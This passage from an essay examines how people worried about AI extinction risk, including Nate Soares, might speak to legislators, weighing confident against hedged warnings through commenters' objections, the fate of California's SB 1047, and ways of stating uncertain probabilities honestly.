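The endorsers also differed in how much of the argument they accepted. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, wrote only that it raised a very serious issue that demands attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was sceptical that AI's current course would lead to extinction. But he allowed that his scepticism might be "a failure of imagination", and he thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. An expert can evidently take a very confident book seriously without being convinced by it, though Shanahan might have said the same of a book that claimed less.

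### What readers objected to

One reader, who disagreed with Soares about many things, didn't believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed. This reader suggested that people find a position they actually hold, such as "there is a real threat and society should do more about it", and state it without apology. Under this advice, someone who puts the risk at 10% can say so as bluntly as Soares states his own view.

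Another worry concerned low probability estimates. Many people have learned to ignore claims that the chance is tiny but the stakes are enormous, because they hear them all the time. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. Soares agreed that this argument is harmful and said that hardly anyone who has studied AI thinks the risk is that small. Others corrected him, and one mentioned Quintin Pope, a well-known sceptic who had apparently put the risk at around 1%. Someone who believes that figure may have no argument available except the high stakes. Some legislators will accept that argument, as Don Beyer did when he said that odds of one in a thousand were enough.

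A commenter called Buck objected to treating claims as obvious when the audience doesn't find them so. Buck thinks speakers should talk differently depending on whether listeners agree with a claim, reject it, are unsure or have never considered it. If a speaker calls a contentious claim obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes them for idiots, and they will feel less free to ask why. Buck tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that AI might want to take what belongs to humans.

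Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He considers it plainly crazy that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. He thinks advocates forget to say this because they spend so much time arguing among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90%. When an official asks how bad things look, he says, they waver over the number instead of firmly calling the companies reckless. Buck doubted that this was a large effect and couldn't think of anyone who wavered before officials for that reason. Both were relying on the people they happened to know, so there is little basis for deciding who is right.

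Later in the exchange, the critic argued that Soares's stories show which beliefs are well received, rather than how to voice them. This is the most damaging objection to using the essay as evidence about confidence. The official at dinner cared more about superintelligence than about Iran, and might have done so even if the guests had raised it nervously. Soares accepted that someone could read the evidence this narrowly. But he thought that even the word "risks" could be evasive, since people in a car hurtling toward a cliff don't propose a discussion of "gravity risks".

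The last objection was about honesty. Another commenter explained why someone who puts the risk at 25% might talk about uncertainty instead of declaring that "this is ridiculous and should stop". Such a person might think a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, and so couldn't honestly call for a stop without specifying what kind. The commenter loosely compared this to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime should end. They were right in a sense, but the regime could end in so many ways that this wasn't a good thing to campaign for with confidence.

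A third person answered that people who reason this way often don't tell outsiders an important part of their view, that they would like development to stop if it could stop safely. Instead, they say that stopping is naive and that they prefer to continue with safeguards. The commenter at 25% admitted sometimes making this mistake and now tries to say "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this". A legislator could learn a good deal from someone who says that and adds that they haven't yet seen a plan for stopping that they trust.

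Geoffrey Miller thought Soares hadn't gone far enough. He argued that advocates should call the people who build such AI evil, because parents who believed someone was threatening their children would denounce that person. Senator Rick Scott's doubts about AI insiders rested on a similar idea of how frightened people behave. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that such language didn't make him want to talk to the people who use it. Calling them evil would also be awkward in a briefing, since many of the experts campaigners quote to legislators work for AI companies or used to.

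### The bill that both sides claim as evidence

The closest thing to a real test is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Soares says it more or less required companies to file annual safety reports, though others describe it as stronger because it also called for safety tests before release. While some of his friends were helping to draft it, he advised them to name the threat of extinction and propose rules strong enough to prevent it. They kept the bill milder than he advised. The legislature weakened it further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

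One of the bill's drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong. The drafter thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a still weaker version might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill was too mild for politicians to see what it was about, so they took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. As evidence, he cites Ted Cruz's remark that regulation would set America behind China and JD Vance's remark that it would entrench the biggest technology companies.

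Soares concedes that the veto fits both readings. His two quotations don't help much, because neither Cruz nor Vance had a say in the bill, as Newsom did. Soares's critic in the comments asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it, and who probably persuaded Newsom, surely wouldn't have. A politician can also take the danger seriously and still accept the China argument. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem, but the answer dismayed some of Soares's friends.

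Later events give the drafter's reading some support. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York enacted its own law that December, and in July 2026 Illinois added a requirement for yearly independent audits. So mild bills can pass, and other states may build on them. But AI had improved greatly since the veto, so the milder text may not be the only reason these bills passed.

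The two sides may agree on each bill's odds of passing. Soares recalls telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would have a better effect on public debate and would matter more if it did pass, though he admits this could be hindsight. Suppose a mild bill has a 40% chance of becoming law and a blunt one 10%, but the blunt law would reduce the danger five times as much. If we count the mild law's benefit as 1, the mild bill's expected benefit is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the blunt bill's is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the blunt bill is the better choice. If the blunt law were only three times as effective, its bill's expected benefit would be 0.3, and the mild bill would be better.

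Soares suspects that SB 1047, though it failed, led politicians to think annual reports could deal with the problem and helped turn Cruz, Vance and some leading Democrats against regulation. A defeated bill about extinction might have hardened their opposition just as much. Even the friend who was impressed by the book's endorsements pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

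### Competence over confidence

ControlAI's advisers name extinction as Soares recommends, but García Martínez doesn't want them to rely on sounding sure. In Parliament, where somebody is always trying to influence lawmakers, confidence is "cheap and often suspect". A lawmaker should look for competence instead, and García Martínez lists three signs of it:

- The adviser admits when a question is outside their expertise.
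- The adviser is open about how certain they are of each claim or proposal.
- The adviser has a real command of the details where a lawmaker would expect it.

García Martínez's advice is compatible with Soares's footnote, because an adviser can say plainly that "AI could kill everyone" and then say how sure they are and why. The advice is also demanding. ControlAI holds that superintelligence cannot be developed safely, and an adviser who follows the advice would have to tell lawmakers how certain they personally are of that.

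García Martínez also warns advisers not to "make arguments others can't repeat". An adviser who changes the message to please one party will lose that party's trust once its members notice that other people heard something different. Someone who tells a Labour MP about extinction and a Conservative only about cyberattacks could lose trust this way, even if both statements are true.

García Martínez would, however, compromise on any policy detail that isn't essential, as a campaigner for carbon pricing might accept either a tax or a trading scheme if both would work. This suggests an answer to Soares's worry about mild requests. An adviser can say, "This bill won't be enough, but it would let the government see what companies are building." The legislator then has less reason to look for a hidden motive.

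The more García Martínez cares about a message, the more negative feedback it takes to change it. This habit is harder to defend as a guide to persuasion, because a message doesn't persuade better when the speaker cares about it. It makes more sense as a way to avoid being talked out of saying what one believes.

### Opening with something else

In the message tests, extinction was the theme least likely to make people act. The technology entrepreneur who reported the British results concluded in 2026 that campaigners shouldn't open with it when trying to build pressure from voters. But the entrepreneur also praised ControlAI for winning over more than a hundred parliamentarians with the extinction message, so the disagreement with Soares is smaller than it first appears.

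There is still a case for opening a meeting with a lawmaker by discussing AI's other harms. Legislators have to justify their time to constituents, who are more likely to ask about children using chatbots than about superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that some rules could help with both these harms and extinction risk. Some people who worry about AI's other effects also think extinction risk is overblown, and they might stop listening if an advocate opens with it.

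A reader of Soares's essay similarly suggested starting with jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, then raising extinction once people were paying attention. A PauseAI campaigner replied that they had once believed this too, expecting recruits to become concerned about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often adopt the moral argument. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded, and media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The campaigner now wants to emphasise extinction first in all campaigning. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, for example, it presented extinction as a major reason to care in all its signs and speeches.

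This is the experience of one organisation, which was trying to recruit supporters rather than persuade legislators. Artists may also have ignored PauseAI because it was known for a different cause. Still, the experience suggests that people who share a group's opponent won't necessarily join the group.

Much of the disagreement disappears if advocates distinguish raising extinction later in a meeting from concealing their concern about it. Soares objects mainly to people who fear superintelligence and never mention it. An adviser who spends the first ten minutes of a 45-minute meeting on chatbots and children, and sincerely cares about that issue, has hidden nothing if she then turns to extinction. But a vote might call the legislator away after those ten minutes. One sentence at the start would ensure that the legislator still heard the warning: "I'm here because I think AI could kill everyone,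 but let me begin with something that has already happened."

### "How likely is this?"

Suppose that a legislator asks an adviser this question. The adviser thinks there is about a 25% chance that AI kills everyone if companies carry on as they are, but isn't at all sure of the figure. The adviser is sure that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Here are three possible answers:

| Answer | Is it honest? | Is it clear? | Can the legislator repeat it? |
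|---|---|---|---|
| "It's certain. If they build it, we all die." | No, the adviser doesn't believe this | Yes | It is easy to remember but hard to defend |
| "There's a range of views, but in extreme scenarios the consequences could be serious." | Every word is true, but the adviser is hiding how worried they are | No | It is safe to repeat but gives colleagues no reason to act |
| "About one in four, if companies carry on like this. That's my judgement, and other experts go much lower or higher. But I'm sure that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and I don't think anyone should build one until somebody does." | Yes | Yes | Only in part, because it is long |

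The third answer is the best of these, but a staffer will probably shorten it to "one in four". The adviser can prevent this by offering a short version that the legislator can check, such as "A senior safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Anthropic is still building it." An opponent would then have to argue with that researcher, Evan Hubinger, instead of the legislator.

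The legislator may also ask where "one in four" comes from. The adviser might explain that they see a 50% chance that companies build superintelligence in the next few decades and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if they do, which multiply to 25%. If each chance could reasonably be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the result could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Explaining this lets the adviser be open about the uncertainty without falling back on "it's hard to say". Advisers who can't explain a number this way should perhaps not give one.

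Whether an answer is honest depends on who gives it. Soares would be misleading the legislator if he said "one in four", because he thinks the danger is far greater. The first answer is much closer to his view, although "certain" goes further than "most likely outcome", the phrase he used with Mounk. A scientist who puts the risk at 2% could use the third answer with a different number, but might not agree with its last sentence. A campaign therefore can't give all its advisers the same script for this question unless they share the same view, though they can all honestly report the same quotations from experts.

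### Persuading and being honest

Soares argues that honest talk is also more effective, though he says people regularly accuse him of trying to escape a trade-off between the two. He values candour highly, so he has a reason to want this to be true, and nobody has tested it on legislators. He and Yudkowsky admit in the book's companion that they have no expertise in political strategy.

A good trial comparing hedged and certain warnings could help advocates choose only among things they believe. Whichever kind won more votes, Soares still couldn't honestly say he was unsure whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and the adviser at 25% still couldn't honestly claim to be certain. An adviser who is unsure can give odds, which listeners in the adviser experiments preferred to "I'm not sure". The adviser can also choose which harm to mention first, which expert to quote and how long to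 talk.

Leaving things out is harder to judge, since nobody can tell a legislator everything in 45 minutes. One reasonable test is whether the legislator would feel misled on learning what the adviser left out. A legislator who spends a year on a bioweapons bill has good reason to feel misled on finding out that the adviser who proposed it always considered bioweapons a side issue. Learning that an adviser on extinction also worries about deepfakes gives a legislator no such reason.

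Legislators know that advocates who think everyone's life is at stake may feel justified in exaggerating somewhat. As in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, such exaggeration would make it harder for careful speakers to convince anyone when they have good reason to be certain.
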